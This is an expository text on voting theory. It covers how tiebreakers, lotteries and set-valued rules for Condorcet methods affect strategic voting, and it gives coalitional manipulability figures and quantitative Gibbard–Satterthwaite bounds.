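A tiebreaker that commits to a winner before the vote gives some voter a reason to lie. A rule can avoid this commitment by drawing lots when there is no Condorcet winner, or by announcing several winners and leaving the choice open.

### A draw from the Smith set

When there is no Condorcet winner, Dasgupta and Maskin's rule picks a member of the Smith set at random, with equal chances. They show that if the true rankings come from a cycle-free set, any coalition that changes the result has a member who risks a worse one. Ties aside, this condition ensures that the true rankings have a Condorcet winner.

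The folk theorem covers the case where the false ballots have a Condorcet winner. Otherwise the rule draws at random from the Smith set, and some candidate y in that set beats or ties with x, the Condorcet winner on the honest ballots. If x is in the Smith set, such a y must exist, because otherwise x would still be the Condorcet winner. If x is outside the set, every member of the set beats x. Since x beat y on the honest ballots, someone in the coalition must have moved y above x although she prefers x to y, and she now risks getting y.

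This does not yet prove that no coalition gains, because a voter might accept a small risk of a worse result for a good chance of a better one. Dasgupta and Maskin assume in a footnote that any chance of a worse result deters her. An earlier draft, *Elections and Strategic Voting* (Dasgupta and Maskin 2019), states the condition in both the abstract and the theorem, which holds there only if voters are "sufficiently risk-averse".

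### How much risk deters a liar

Three voters are enough to test the assumption:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | a | b | c |
| Middle | b | a | b |
| Worst | c | c | a |

Candidate b beats each of the others two to one. If voter 1 buries b by reporting a > c > b, then c beats b, b beats a and a beats c, and each candidate wins with probability 1/3.

Suppose voter 1 values a at 1, b at v and c at 0, where v is between 0 and 1. Voting honestly gives her v. Lying gives her (1 + v)/3 on average under the lottery, so she gains whenever v is below one half, meaning that she values b closer to c than to a. Under the fixed-default rule with a as the default, the same lie elects a for certain, and she gains whatever v is. The lottery therefore removes the incentive to lie for some voters but not all.

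With more candidates, the risk can be much smaller. Suppose voter 1 ranks a > b > w > e, voter 2 ranks w > a > b > e, and voter 3 ranks e > w > a > b. These rankings are single-peaked along the line b, a, w, e, and w is the Condorcet winner. If voter 1 swaps w and e at the bottom of her ballot, e beats w, w beats a and b, and both a and b beat e, so all four candidates are in the Smith set. A uniform random tiebreaker then elects someone she prefers to w with probability one half and someone she likes less with probability one quarter. If she values a, b, w and e at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the swap raises her average from 1 to 1.5.

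The same pattern holds for any number of candidates. If she prefers eight candidates to w instead of two, and the other two voters rank them as they ranked a and b, the chance of e falls to one in ten. She is deterred only if w is worth at least eight ninths as much to her as the average of the eight.

A lottery can also give voters a reason to break a real cycle. Suppose the honest ballots are x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, and each voter values her first choice at 1, her second at v and her last at 0. Each voter expects (1 + v)/3 from the draw, and each can make her second choice the Condorcet winner by ranking that candidate first. If the others vote honestly, she gains by doing this when v is above one half. But if voters 1 and 2 both do it, z wins, and z is voter 1's last choice.

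### No lottery removes the problem

One might hope that unequal chances would work better, but the cycle rules this out too. Let the chances of x, y and z at the cycle be p, q and r. Since each voter could have her second choice for certain, honesty is best for all three only if

- p + vq ≥ v for voter 1,
- q + vr ≥ v for voter 2,
- r + vp ≥ v for voter 3.

Because the chances add up to one, adding the three lines gives 1 + v ≥ 3v, so v is at most one half.

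The lies that create this cycle give the opposite condition. Any ballot in the cycle could be a lie by a voter whose true second choice would have won had she been honest. Lying must not help her in any of the three cases, and adding up these requirements gives 1 + v ≤ 3v, so v ≥ 1/2. Only v = 1/2 meets both conditions, and then p, q and r must all be one third.

A rule that uses lotteries is fully strategyproof only if honest voting is best for every utility a voter might have, so no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is fully strategyproof. This also follows from Gibbard's 1977 theorem on random dictatorships. In the election with Red and Blue, Purple is the Condorcet winner, but she wins with probability 25% if every ballot is equally likely to be the one that decides.

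A rule can do somewhat better if it never makes any candidate certain to win. For example, it can pick two candidates at random and elect the one a majority prefers. A voter can affect the result only by how she ranks these two, so she has no reason to lie. The Condorcet winner wins whenever she is one of the two, which happens with probability 2/m when there are m candidates. This is two thirds with three candidates and one fifth with ten. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) cites a result that no strategyproof lottery rule can guarantee her a higher probability.

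### Voters with known utilities

Full strategyproofness may be too strong a requirement, since it covers voters with every possible utility. Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, requires only that voters with certain utilities have no reason to lie. With three candidates and evenly spaced utilities (v = 1/2), no single voter can gain by lying under the Condorcet rule with an equal lottery over all candidates as its tiebreaker. If the number of voters is odd, this is the only lottery rule that elects Condorcet winners and has this property, and it has the property only when v = 1/2.

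With four or more candidates, even this exception disappears, because the two conditions now concern different candidates. A voter has no incentive to break cycles only if her second choice is worth at most half as much to her as her favourite, counting her last choice as zero. She has no incentive to create cycles only if her second-to-last choice is worth at least half as much as her favourite. Both conditions cannot hold, because she prefers her second choice to her second-to-last. Lederer uses this conflict to prove that with at least four candidates and at least five voters, no lottery rule that elects Condorcet winners is strategyproof, even if all voters are known to have the same utilities for their first choice, second choice and so on. The proof does not cover electorates of six or eight voters.

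A more modest aim is to elect any candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first. One of Lederer's rules does this, and if there is no such candidate, it draws one with equal chances from those with at least one first place. With three candidates, voters whose v is at most one half cannot gain by misreporting their preferences. A voter with a higher v may prefer to give her second choice the last vote needed for a majority. But the rule does not ensure that a compromise candidate wins. In the election with Red, Purple and Blue, nobody has a majority of first places, so each would have a one-third chance of winning.

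### A weaker test for lotteries

Brandt and Lederer still allow all utility functions but change what counts as a successful lie. Under *weak strategyproofness*, a lie succeeds only if it benefits the voter for every utility function that fits their ranking. Voter 1's lie in the table fails this test because it makes voter 1 worse off if v is above one half.

The Condorcet rule with an equal lottery over all candidates passes, and the proof takes three steps:

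- Suppose the lie replaces a Condorcet winner with the lottery. The lottery includes the voter's last choice, so it can be better for all utilities only if the Condorcet winner was already her last choice. But then she already ranks the winner below everyone, and no lie of hers can do more damage.
- Suppose the lie replaces the lottery with a Condorcet winner. This is better for all utilities only if the new winner is her favourite, whom she already ranks first.
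- A lie that replaces one Condorcet winner with another never helps, by the folk theorem.

Weak strategyproofness allows rules that are almost deterministic, however. Brandt and Lederer show that a rule is weakly strategyproof if it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one and otherwise gives each candidate a chance proportional to some power of the number of pairwise contests she wins. In the earlier example with five candidates, voter 1 prefers c to the Condorcet winner a and can lie so that c has the most pairwise wins. Candidate c then has three wins, a, d and e have two each, and b has one, so with the tenth power c wins with a probability of 95%. The lie does not count as a successful manipulation because there is a 3% chance that b, d or e wins, all of whom voter 1 likes less than a, but few voters would be deterred by so small a risk.

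Even the weak test conflicts with efficiency. The equal lottery over all candidates can elect someone whom every voter ranks last. Brandt and Lederer study rules that choose a group of candidates and draw the winner from it with equal chances. They prove that with at least five candidates and an odd number of voters, also at least five, no such rule can pass the weak test while also electing Condorcet winners and excluding any candidate if all voters prefer the same other candidate. They conjecture that this also holds for rules that draw with unequal chances.

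### Announcing several winners

The other way to avoid committing to a tiebreaker is to return a set of candidates without specifying how the final winner is chosen. Whether a voter can gain by lying then depends on how she compares sets. Under a cautious comparison that Kelly proposed in 1977, a voter prefers a set X to a set Y if she likes every member of X at least as much as every member of Y, and some member of X more than some member of Y. Many pairs of sets cannot be compared this way, and a lie that changes the outcome from one set in such a pair to the other does not count as a gain. Brandt (2015), in *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness*, describes this as a model of voters who know nothing about how ties will be broken.

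Many rules fail even this mild test. Suppose two voters rank a > b > c, two rank c > a > b, and the fifth ranks b > c > a. Then a beats b by four to one, b beats c by three to two, and c beats a by three to two. Minimax returns both a and c, since the worst defeat of each is by one vote. If the fifth voter instead reports c > b > a, c becomes the Condorcet winner and wins alone. She gains because she prefers c alone to a tie between a and c.

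Under the rule that returns the Smith set, the same lie changes the result from all three candidates to c. This does not count as a gain, because her favourite, b, was among the winners when she voted honestly.

Brandt uses a condition called *set-monotonicity* to explain which rules pass. It requires the set of winners to stay the same when a voter moves a candidate who is not in the set further down her ballot. The Smith set meets this condition. When a candidate outside the Smith set moves down, every member still beats every outsider, and the majorities among the members do not change, so no smaller group qualifies.

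To see why the condition is enough, suppose a voter's honest ballot produces the set Y, a lie produces X, and she prefers X to Y in Kelly's sense. Let m be her least favorite member of X. Then X contains only m and candidates she prefers to m, while Y contains only m and candidates she likes less. Consider a third ballot that ranks m and everyone she prefers to m at the top, in the order the lie ranks them, and everyone else below, in their honest order.

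The new ballot differs from the honest one only in the order of the top group. The only member of Y in that group is m, who was last in it, so m cannot have fallen. By set-monotonicity, the winners are still Y. Compared with the lie, the new ballot moves down only candidates she likes less than m. None of them belongs to X, so the winners are still X. The same ballot cannot produce both sets, so no such lie exists. The argument also works if several voters change their ballots together, so coalitions cannot gain either.

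For a resolute rule, set-monotonicity is the same as the strong monotonicity in Reny's proof, which only trivial rules satisfy when at least three candidates can win. Nontrivial rules can satisfy set-monotonicity if they may return several winners.

Two smaller sets also pass. A candidate x *covers* y if x beats y and everyone whom y beats. The *minimal covering set* is the smallest group such that, if any outsider joins, one of its members covers that outsider within the enlarged group. The *bipartisan set* comes from a game in which two parties each name a candidate, and the party whose candidate wins the pairwise vote wins. It contains the candidates whom a party would sometimes name if it played optimally.

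The difference matters in the example with a, b, w and e. After voter 1 lies, the Smith set contains b, although all three voters prefer a to b. Here a covers b, because a beats both b and e, while b beats only e. The minimal covering set and the bipartisan set both consist of a, w and e.

### When voters may rank candidates equally

All of these results require strict rankings. Brandt proves that if voters may be indifferent between candidates and there are more than two candidates, then for some number of voters, every Condorcet extension sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their preferences, even in Kelly's sense.

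For three candidates, the proof uses nine voters. For each candidate, two voters rank that candidate last and are indifferent between the other two. The remaining three voters have the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. The rule must return at least one winner, and we can suppose that b is among them because the argument for a and c is the same. The two indifferent voters who rank b last then change their ballots, one after the other, to a > c > b. After both changes, a beats b by four to three and c by five to four, so a wins alone.

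One of the two changes must have removed b from the set of winners. If it was the first, the first voter gained, because b is her last choice and she doesn't care which of the others wins. If it was the second, the second voter gained for the same reason. Each voter only reported a preference between two candidates she considers equally good.

### Optimists and pessimists

Kelly's comparison leaves open what a voter does when she cannot compare two sets. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz considered two kinds of voter who can always compare them, an optimist, who judges a set by its best member, and a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. Their theorem, published in 2000, concerns rules for at least three candidates under which each candidate wins alone at some profile. Under any such rule, either there is a voter whose favourite is always among the winners, or an optimist or a pessimist can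 gain by lying at some profile.

With three or more voters, no Condorcet extension keeps one voter's favourite among the winners at all times, because the other voters can make someone else the Condorcet winner, who then wins alone. So every Condorcet extension is open to manipulation by one of the two types. Under the rule that returns the Smith set, both can gain when there are three candidates:

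| How the voter compares results | Creating a cycle (second choice becomes a three-way tie) | Breaking a cycle (three-way tie becomes second choice) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | gains | loses |
| Pessimist | loses | gains |
| Equal chances, v below 1/2 | gains | loses |
| Equal chances, v above 1/2 | loses | gains |
| Kelly's comparison | no verdict | no verdict |

How much the theorem matters depends on whether voters think in this way. In their paper on the top cycle, another name for the Smith set, Brandt and Lederer object that impossibility results of this kind rely on strong assumptions. One such assumption is that a voter with the ranking a > b > c would lie to replace a tie between a and c with b. A pessimist has that preference, as does anyone who expects a fair draw and whose v is above one half, though there may be no such voters in the electorate.

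Botan and Endriss require only that voters have no reason to lie when there is a true Condorcet winner, and they call Condorcet extensions that achieve this *robust*. They show that every Condorcet extension that passes Kelly's test is robust if voters are pessimists. When everyone votes honestly, the result is a single candidate w, so a lie that changes it must bring in someone the liar likes less than w, which deters a pessimist. Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption about lotteries is the same kind of pessimism.

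Some rules fail Kelly's test but are robust against pessimists. One is the *minimal extending set*, which always lies within the Smith set. No rule that depends only on the majorities and treats all candidates alike is robust against every way of comparing sets, since an optimist would prefer a three-way tie that includes her first choice to a win for her second choice.

The lie that Botan and Endriss use against Copeland's rule and its relatives replaces one single winner with another, so the voter who tells it benefits however voters compare sets of winners. A rule of this kind can therefore be robust only if it leaves a tie at every profile without a Condorcet winner.

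### Choosing one winner from the set

An election for a single office cannot end with a tie. If the organisers announce a fixed order for choosing from the Smith set, the procedure is a resolute rule again, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. If they keep the order secret instead, the set comparison named after Peter Fishburn fits the case. A voter prefers X to Y if every order gives her a result from X at least as good as the one from Y, and some order gives her a better one.

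Brandt and Lederer prove that the Smith set passes this test as well, even for groups of voters. It is the only rule that does so among those that depend only on the pairwise margins, return the same set if every voter is duplicated, and can return any group of candidates at some profile. With five or more candidates, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set fail. The Smith set rule still passes if one removes candidates like b, whom nobody prefers to a, before finding the Smith set, but not if one removes them afterwards.

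The test requires voters to be ignorant of the order, though, and they may have a good guess. Take the first three voters again, and suppose voter 1 thinks that a tie of all three would be settled for a with probability p and for c with probability q. Creating the cycle pays for her if

p(1 − v) > qv.

If a is the known default, q is zero and she always gains from the lie. With a fair draw, or a secret order she knows nothing about, p equals q and she gains if v is below one half. If she thinks a is twice as likely as c, she gains if v is below two thirds. If a chair chooses after the vote and everyone knows that the chair's favourite is a, q is again zero and she always gains.

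## What coalitions can always do when no Condorcet winner exists

Since no tiebreaker prevents every lie, we can instead count the profiles at which a single voter or a coalition gains by lying.

A rule has more difficulty passing the test when voters can lie together. In the earlier cycle with nine voters, no single voter can gain by lying if x is the default. But if two of the three voters with the ranking y > z > x put z first, z has five of the nine first places and wins, which both of them prefer to x. The test becomes easier if it measures how many profiles a rule fails at, since a rule can then fail at a few and still do well. *Coalitional resistance* combines both changes by measuring how few profiles allow a joint lie to succeed and how many voters it takes.

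Durand uses the French presidential election of 2002 to argue that large coalitions matter even though they are hard to organise. In the first round Jacques Chirac, on the right, got 19.9% of the votes, Jean-Marie Le Pen, on the far right, 16.9%, and Lionel Jospin, on the left, 16.2%. Chirac then beat Le Pen with 82.2%. According to some polls, Jospin would have beaten any opponent in the second round. If so, the voters who preferred Jospin to Chirac could have elected Jospin by uniting in the first round. They didn't, and learned only afterwards that voting honestly had given them a worse result. Durand counts their regret, and the doubt it casts on the result, as harms that arise even when everyone votes honestly.

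### The majority argument

Say that a rule gives *majority power* if any group of more than half of the voters can elect any candidate it agrees on, provided its members know how the others vote. Every Condorcet extension gives majority power, because the group can simply rank that candidate first. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Borda count give it too. For all these rules, one part of manipulation is unavoidable:

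> If a rule gives majority power, a coalition can manipulate it at every profile where each candidate loses some pairwise vote.

When no Condorcet winner exists, some coalition can always gain by misreporting its preferences. Let w be the winner at a profile with no Condorcet winner. Some candidate x beats w, so more than half of the voters prefer x to w. If they all rank x first, x becomes the Condorcet winner and is elected, so they all gain.

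Suppose 35 of 100 voters rank x > y > z, 33 rank y > z > x, and 32 rank z > x > y. Then x beats y by 67 to 33, y beats z by 68 to 32, and z beats x by 65 to 35. If x is the default, x wins. The 32 voters in the last group already rank z first, so if 19 of the 33 in the middle group do the same, z has 51 first places and wins, which gives those 19 their second choice instead of their last.

Another tiebreaker would only change who lies:

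| Winner under honest voting | Rival whom a majority prefers | Smallest number of liars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x | z, by 65 to 35 | 19 of the 33 with y > z > x |
| y | x, by 67 to 33 | 16 of the 32 with z > x > y |
| z | y, by 68 to 32 | 18 of the 35 with x > y > z |

Under the Borda count, a majority may have to do more than rank its candidate first to elect that candidate. In the earlier example with five voters, three rank a > b > c and two rank b > c > a, and b wins. If two of the three move b to last place, a wins with six points to b's five and c's four.

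The argument fails for some rules, such as the *veto* rule, under which each voter votes against one candidate and the candidate with the fewest votes against wins. Suppose voters 1, 2 and 3 rank a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, and ties go to the first candidate in the alphabet. Each candidate gets one vote against, so a wins. Voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a, but voter 1 votes against c, so they would need to cast at least two votes against each of a and b, and they have only two votes in total. No coalition can gain at this profile, though coalitions can manipulate the veto rule at 57 of the 216 profiles.

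### Ballots that no group wants to change

Game theorists call a set of ballots a *strong equilibrium* if no group of voters can get a result that all its members prefer by changing their ballots while everyone else keeps theirs. A coalition can manipulate a profile exactly when honest voting is not a strong equilibrium there. One can then ask what happens if voters keep adjusting their ballots until no group wants to change.

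*Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners* (Sertel and Sanver, 2004) opens with a story about Rowland Hill, who taught in his father's school. The pupils elected a committee by standing beside the boy they liked best. Boys in the largest groups saw that their favourite did not need them all, and some moved to help another candidate. Supporters of unpopular boys moved to their next choice. With one place to fill and plurality voting, this movement could stop only at a strong equilibrium.

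Sertel and Sanver consider rules that treat all voters alike and elect any candidate whom a majority ranks first. The fixed-default rule is one, and so are plurality and instant-runoff voting with a fixed order for ties. If the number of voters is odd, the candidates who can win at a strong equilibrium are exactly the Condorcet winners. The proof has two halves:

- If c is the Condorcet winner, let everyone report c first. Only a minority prefers any given rival to c, so if that minority changes its ballots, a majority still has c on top and c still wins.
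- If x is not the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers some y to x. Whatever ballots elected x, this majority can put y first and elect y.

With an even number of voters, every Condorcet winner can win at a strong equilibrium, and every candidate who wins at one is undefeated.

In the earlier example with 101 voters, 40 rank a first, 35 rank b first, and 26 rank c first and b second, so plurality elects a from honest ballots. The 26 prefer b to a, and once they vote for b, it wins with 61 votes. Nobody who prefers a or c can then change the result. So plurality, which ignores pairwise contests, still elects the Condorcet winner if the voters keep adjusting their ballots.

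When majorities form a cycle, no set of ballots, honest or false, is stable under these rules, because some majority can always elect a candidate it prefers to the winner. In the example with 100 voters, suppose the 19 liars have elected z. Then 68 voters, including those 19, prefer y to z and can elect y. Once y wins, 67 voters prefer x and can elect x, and so on. *Voting games of resolute social choice correspondences*, by Ertemel, Kutlu and Sanver, extends the link between strong equilibria and Condorcet's principle to rules that elect several mutually compatible candidates.

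A rule can make honest voting stable at some cycles by requiring more than a majority. Suppose x is the status quo and another candidate needs 67 of the 100 first places to replace it. The 65 voters who prefer z to x are two short, so x stays and no coalition can gain. Sertel and Sanver describe such results with a weaker notion of Condorcet winner, a candidate such that fewer than q voters prefer any one rival to it. Such a candidate always exists if q is more than two thirds of the electorate with three candidates, three quarters with four, or four fifths with five. But the same rule would also keep x if 66 voters ranked z first.

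Durand shows that every way of denying majority power has a drawback of this kind. Suppose some majority cannot elect c against certain ballots cast by the minority. Let a be the winner when the minority casts those ballots and the majority casts some arbitrary ballots. Now suppose that everyone in the majority really ranks c first and a second, and everyone in the minority ranks a first. Minority voters already have their favorite, and majority voters prefer only c to a but cannot elect c. These ballots are therefore a strong equilibrium in which a wins, even though more than half of the voters rank c first.

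### How often there is no Condorcet winner

For an odd number of voters, the majority argument applies to every profile without a Condorcet winner. With three candidates, these profiles make up 5.6% of the total for three voters (12 cycles among 216 profiles), 6.9% for five voters, and 7.5% for seven. These figures count every profile equally, as if each voter were equally likely to have any ranking.

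For a very large electorate and three candidates, we can calculate the limit. For a single voter, write +1 if she prefers x to y and −1 if not, and do the same for x and z. The product of the two numbers is +1 if she ranks x first or last and −1 if she ranks x in the middle, so it averages 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. This is the correlation between the margins of x over y and of x over z. In a large electorate, the two margins follow a bell-shaped joint distribution, and the probability that both are positive is

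1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three candidates has about a 0.304 chance of being the Condorcet winner, and only one can be, so the chance that there is none is 1 − 3 × 0.304, or about 8.8%. The same method gives about 17.5% for four candidates, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) tabulates these probabilities by numbers of voters and candidates.

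The majority argument requires every candidate to lose to some other candidate, which is less common in small electorates with an even number of voters because every loss is then by at least two votes. With four voters and three candidates, each of the three majorities in a cycle would need three votes, or nine in total. Each ranking agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so four voters supply at most eight. Every such profile therefore has an undefeated candidate, and the majority argument never applies. With six voters and three candidates, it applies to only 180 of the 46,656 profiles. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still guarantees a manipulation in these electorates, but it must be found by a different argument.

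Real elections rarely lack a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 536 of 538 ranked-ballot elections in the United States and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) goes beyond politics to include data such as sports seasons and city rankings. In that collection, 86% of the elections had a Condorcet winner and another 8% had an undefeated candidate but no Condorcet winner, which leaves 6% where the majority argument applies. For the city rankings, the corresponding figures are 37%, 28% and 35%.

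A simple model explains why large political elections usually have a Condorcet winner. Each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise draws a ranking at random. The candidate at the top of the favoured ranking then has an expected share of θ + (1 − θ)/2 against any rival, which is more than half whenever θ is positive. At θ = 2%, for example, the expected share is 51%, and in an electorate of 100,000 chance almost never erases a lead of that size. Durand, who uses this model to compare voting rules, notes that the probability of having no Condorcet winner tends to zero as the electorate grows. This fails when θ = 0, where all rankings are equally likely. Cycles are even more common under some other distributions. If voters drew only from x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y, with equal probability, a large electorate would almost always have a cycle.

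### Adding a Condorcet check to another rule

Condorcifying an existing rule, so that it serves only as the fallback, might seem to create new opportunities to lie. Voters can now trigger the old rule by burying a Condorcet winner, which they could not do when the old rule applied everywhere. Durand and colleagues prove that this never makes matters worse for a rule with majority power:

If a rule gives majority power, a coalition can manipulate its condorcified version only at profiles where a coalition could already manipulate the original.

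For strict rankings, the proof is short. Suppose no coalition can manipulate the old rule at some profile, and let w be the rule's winner there.

1. By the majority argument, no candidate beats w at this profile. So nobody else is the Condorcet winner, and the condorcified rule elects w too.
2. Suppose a coalition could now lie and get y from the condorcified rule. At most half of the voters prefer y to w, and the liars, who all do, already rank y above w. So y does not beat w on the false ballots either, and y is not the Condorcet winner there.
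3. The condorcified rule must therefore have elected y by falling back on the old rule. But then the same lie would have elected y under the old rule, which contradicts the assumption.

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman found this result independently. It holds for each profile, so coalitions can manipulate the condorcified rule no more often than the original, however voters' rankings are distributed. For example, with five voters and three candidates, adding the Condorcet check to the Borda count, which gives Black's rule, cuts the share of profiles that coalitions can manipulate from 44% to 27%.

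The theorem fails without the condition on majorities. A rule that always elects d cannot be manipulated, and neither can a dictatorship. Condorcifying the first gives the fixed-default rule, and Condorcifying the second gives the rule under which a chair settles every cycle. With three voters and three candidates, both Condorcified rules can be manipulated at 24 profiles. So the theorem does not show that a fixed default is less manipulable than always electing d.

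Equal rankings need care as well. If voters may be indifferent between candidates, the theorem holds only if the check requires a Condorcet winner to have more than half of the whole electorate behind her in each contest. It can fail if she only needs more supporters than her opponent has. Durand and colleagues give an example with five voters and a default a:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
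| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a > b > c | a = c > b | b > a = c | b > c > a | c > a > b |

Candidate c beats a by two votes to one, with two voters indifferent. If voter 4 moves c above b, c also beats b, by three to two. Under the looser check, c then wins and voter 4 gains. Under the strict check, a still wins because only two of the five voters prefer c to a. Durand's 2015 thesis shows that the looser check also adds opportunities for manipulation to some rules in common use, including instant-runoff voting and approval voting. For plurality, the looser check does better than the strict one. *Condorcet criterion and reduction of coalitional manipulability* (2016) extends the theorem for the strict check to ballots of any kind, such as grades.

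An organiser who wants a rule with majority power and as few manipulable profiles as possible need only consider Condorcet extensions, because condorcifying any other rule with majority power never adds manipulable profiles. Some Condorcet extensions are still manipulable at more profiles than some other rules. With the same five voters and three candidates, coalitions can manipulate plain instant-runoff voting at 9% of the profiles, a third of the figure for Black's rule.

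### Resistant Condorcet winners

If a profile has a resistant Condorcet winner w, then w wins under every Condorcet extension and no coalition can gain by lying. A Condorcet winner w is resistant if, for any two other candidates, more than half of the voters rank w above both. The argument used for the fixed-default rule works for any tiebreaker.

Durand and colleagues show that only these profiles are safe in this sense. If w is not resistant, there are rivals d and e such that at most half of the voters rank w above both. The voters who prefer d to w can then bury w below e and leave the profile without a Condorcet winner, as under the fixed-default rule. Some tiebreaker elects d in the resulting profile.

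With three candidates, w is resistant exactly when a majority ranks w first. With more candidates, w can be resistant without a majority of first places. Durand gives an example with nine voters and five candidates. One voter ranks A first. The other eight form four pairs, each with its own favourite among the remaining candidates, and all eight rank A second. For any two rivals, the other two pairs and the first voter rank A above both. These are five of the nine voters, so A is resistant with a single first place. Instant-runoff voting eliminates A in the first round, and the seven voters who prefer A to the eventual winner could together elect A instead. Adding the Condorcet check makes this profile immune to manipulation. In general, if a rule with majority power does not elect a resistant Condorcet winner at some profile, condorcifying the rule strictly reduces its set of manipulable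 profiles.

In the model with a favoured ranking, the voters who rank the leading candidate above two given rivals make up θ + (1 − θ)/3 of a large electorate, which is more than half once θ exceeds one quarter. Above that point, every Condorcet extension is almost always safe from coalitions. Below it, safety depends on the tiebreaker. With three candidates, if the fixed default is the leading candidate, she is almost always the Condorcet winner and nobody can gain. If the default is one of the other two, her supporters can almost always create a cycle by burying the leader, at any θ below one quarter. Falling back on instant-runoff voting keeps the rule safe for every positive θ, while Black's rule fails for θ up to one quarter.

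Durand constructs a tiebreaker for six or more candidates that is as bad as the theory allows, because coalitions can manipulate the resulting rule at every profile that has no resistant Condorcet winner. With six candidates, the tiebreaker numbers the possible orders of three candidates from 1 to 6. When there is no Condorcet winner, it takes the number for the order of each ballot's bottom three, and the sum of these numbers modulo 6 determines the winner. Supporters of d put d, e and w in the top three places to create the cycle. One of them then arranges her bottom three so that the sum elects d.

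### Between the floor and the ceiling

For any Condorcet extension, the manipulable profiles thus include all those where every candidate loses some pairwise vote, and none of those with a resistant Condorcet winner. Durand computed the first three columns of percentages below, and the last follows from counting first places:

| Voters and candidates | No Condorcet winner | Least manipulable Condorcet extension | Fixed-default rule | No resistant Condorcet winner |
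| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| 5 and 3 | 6.9% | 9.3% | 20.1% | 37.0% |
| 7 and 3 | 7.5% | 11.4% | 27.3% | 48.0% |
| 3 and 4 | 11.1% | 19.4% | 22.8% | 37.5% |

The first column of percentages is a lower bound for every tiebreaker. The second column is higher because no tiebreaker can make every profile with a Condorcet winner safe from manipulation when the number of voters is odd. The second column is the true minimum because, by the theorem on condorcified rules, no rule with majority power has a lower percentage, whether or not it elects Condorcet winners. The choice of tiebreaker can affect which profiles make up the difference between the two columns, but it cannot remove that difference.

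The number of manipulable profiles beyond those in the second column depends on the tiebreaker. With three voters and three candidates there are none, since every tiebreaker leaves exactly 24 manipulable profiles. With seven voters, using a default candidate as the tiebreaker gives coalitions more than twice as many opportunities to manipulate as the best tiebreaker does, although the same profiles have cycles under both.

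## How often manipulation is possible and how many voters it takes

With seven voters and three candidates, coalitions can manipulate the fixed-default rule at 27% of profiles and the least manipulable Condorcet extension at 11%. Most elections have far more voters, and then it also matters how many of them must misreport their preferences together for a manipulation to work.

### A minimum for every rule

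The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that at least one profile is manipulable. With 100 voters and three candidates there are 6^100 profiles, so one manipulable profile would hardly matter. Quantitative versions of the theorem show that manipulable profiles cannot be that rare unless the rule is very close to a trivial one. The distance between two rules is the share of profiles at which they elect different candidates. The near-dictatorship described earlier departs from voter 1's favourite at one of 216 profiles, so its distance from a dictatorship is 1/216.

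*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) covers rules for three candidates and n voters that are at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with at most two possible winners. A single voter can manipulate such a rule at a share of at least Cε^6/n of the profiles, where C is a positive constant. If the rule treats all candidates alike, the bound improves to a constant times ε²/n. The proof, like Gibbard's, builds a collective ranking from the rule. If the rule is rarely manipulable, this ranking rarely contains a cycle. Quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem then show that the ranking is close to a dictatorship or nearly always puts the same candidate at the top or the bottom.

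For four or more candidates, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, prove a lower bound of

ε² / (10^4 · n^3 · m^30),

where m is the number of candidates and ε the distance to the nearest dictatorship. They picture the profiles as a space with one region for each winner, and show that the places where three regions meet take up a substantial share of it. Near such a place a few voters can bring about three different results between them, so the ordinary theorem, applied to those few voters, yields a successful lie.

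Their bound assumes that the rule treats all candidates alike, which a rule with a default candidate or a fixed order does not. Mossel and Rácz removed this assumption in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*. Their bound holds for any rule with three or more candidates:

ε^15 / (10^39 · n^67 · m^166).

Here ε is the distance to the nearest rule that no single voter can manipulate. For three voters and three candidates, the bound is below 10^−150, whereas a single manipulable profile is 1/216 of the total. Mossel and Rácz did not look for the best constants. The result matters because the bound shrinks only like a power of n, while the number of profiles grows exponentially.

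Condorcet extensions are far from every safe rule, whatever the tiebreaker. In a large electorate with three candidates and equally likely rankings, each candidate is the Condorcet winner at about 30% of profiles. A rule that never elects one of the three therefore differs from any Condorcet extension at at least about 30% of profiles, and a dictatorship differs at about 60% or more. So ε is at least about 0.3, and adding voters cannot make manipulation exponentially rare.

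Successful lies are easy to find under some Condorcet rules, although some researchers have hoped they would be too hard to find. Conitzer and Walsh describe a procedure for minimax and Copeland's rule. The voter ranks the candidate she wants to elect first, then fills each following place with any candidate who can stand there without making the first one lose. For instant-runoff voting and some other rules the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But hard cases may be rare. Mossel and Rácz show that if we pick a profile, a voter and four neighbouring candidates on her ballot at random, and shuffle those four, the chance of hitting a successful lie also shrinks only like a power of n and m.

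### How many liars a lie needs

Condorcet remarked in 1785 that each voter has very little influence in a large election. We can estimate how little by assuming that all rankings are equally likely, which researchers call *Impartial Culture*. Each voter then adds one to the margin between two candidates or subtracts one, as if she tossed a coin. With n voters, the margin is typically about √n, which is 10 for 100 voters and 1,000 for a million.

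A group of B voters can change a margin by at most 2B, so it can reverse a majority only if the margin is smaller than 2B. With n voters, the chance of a margin that small is proportional to B/√n.

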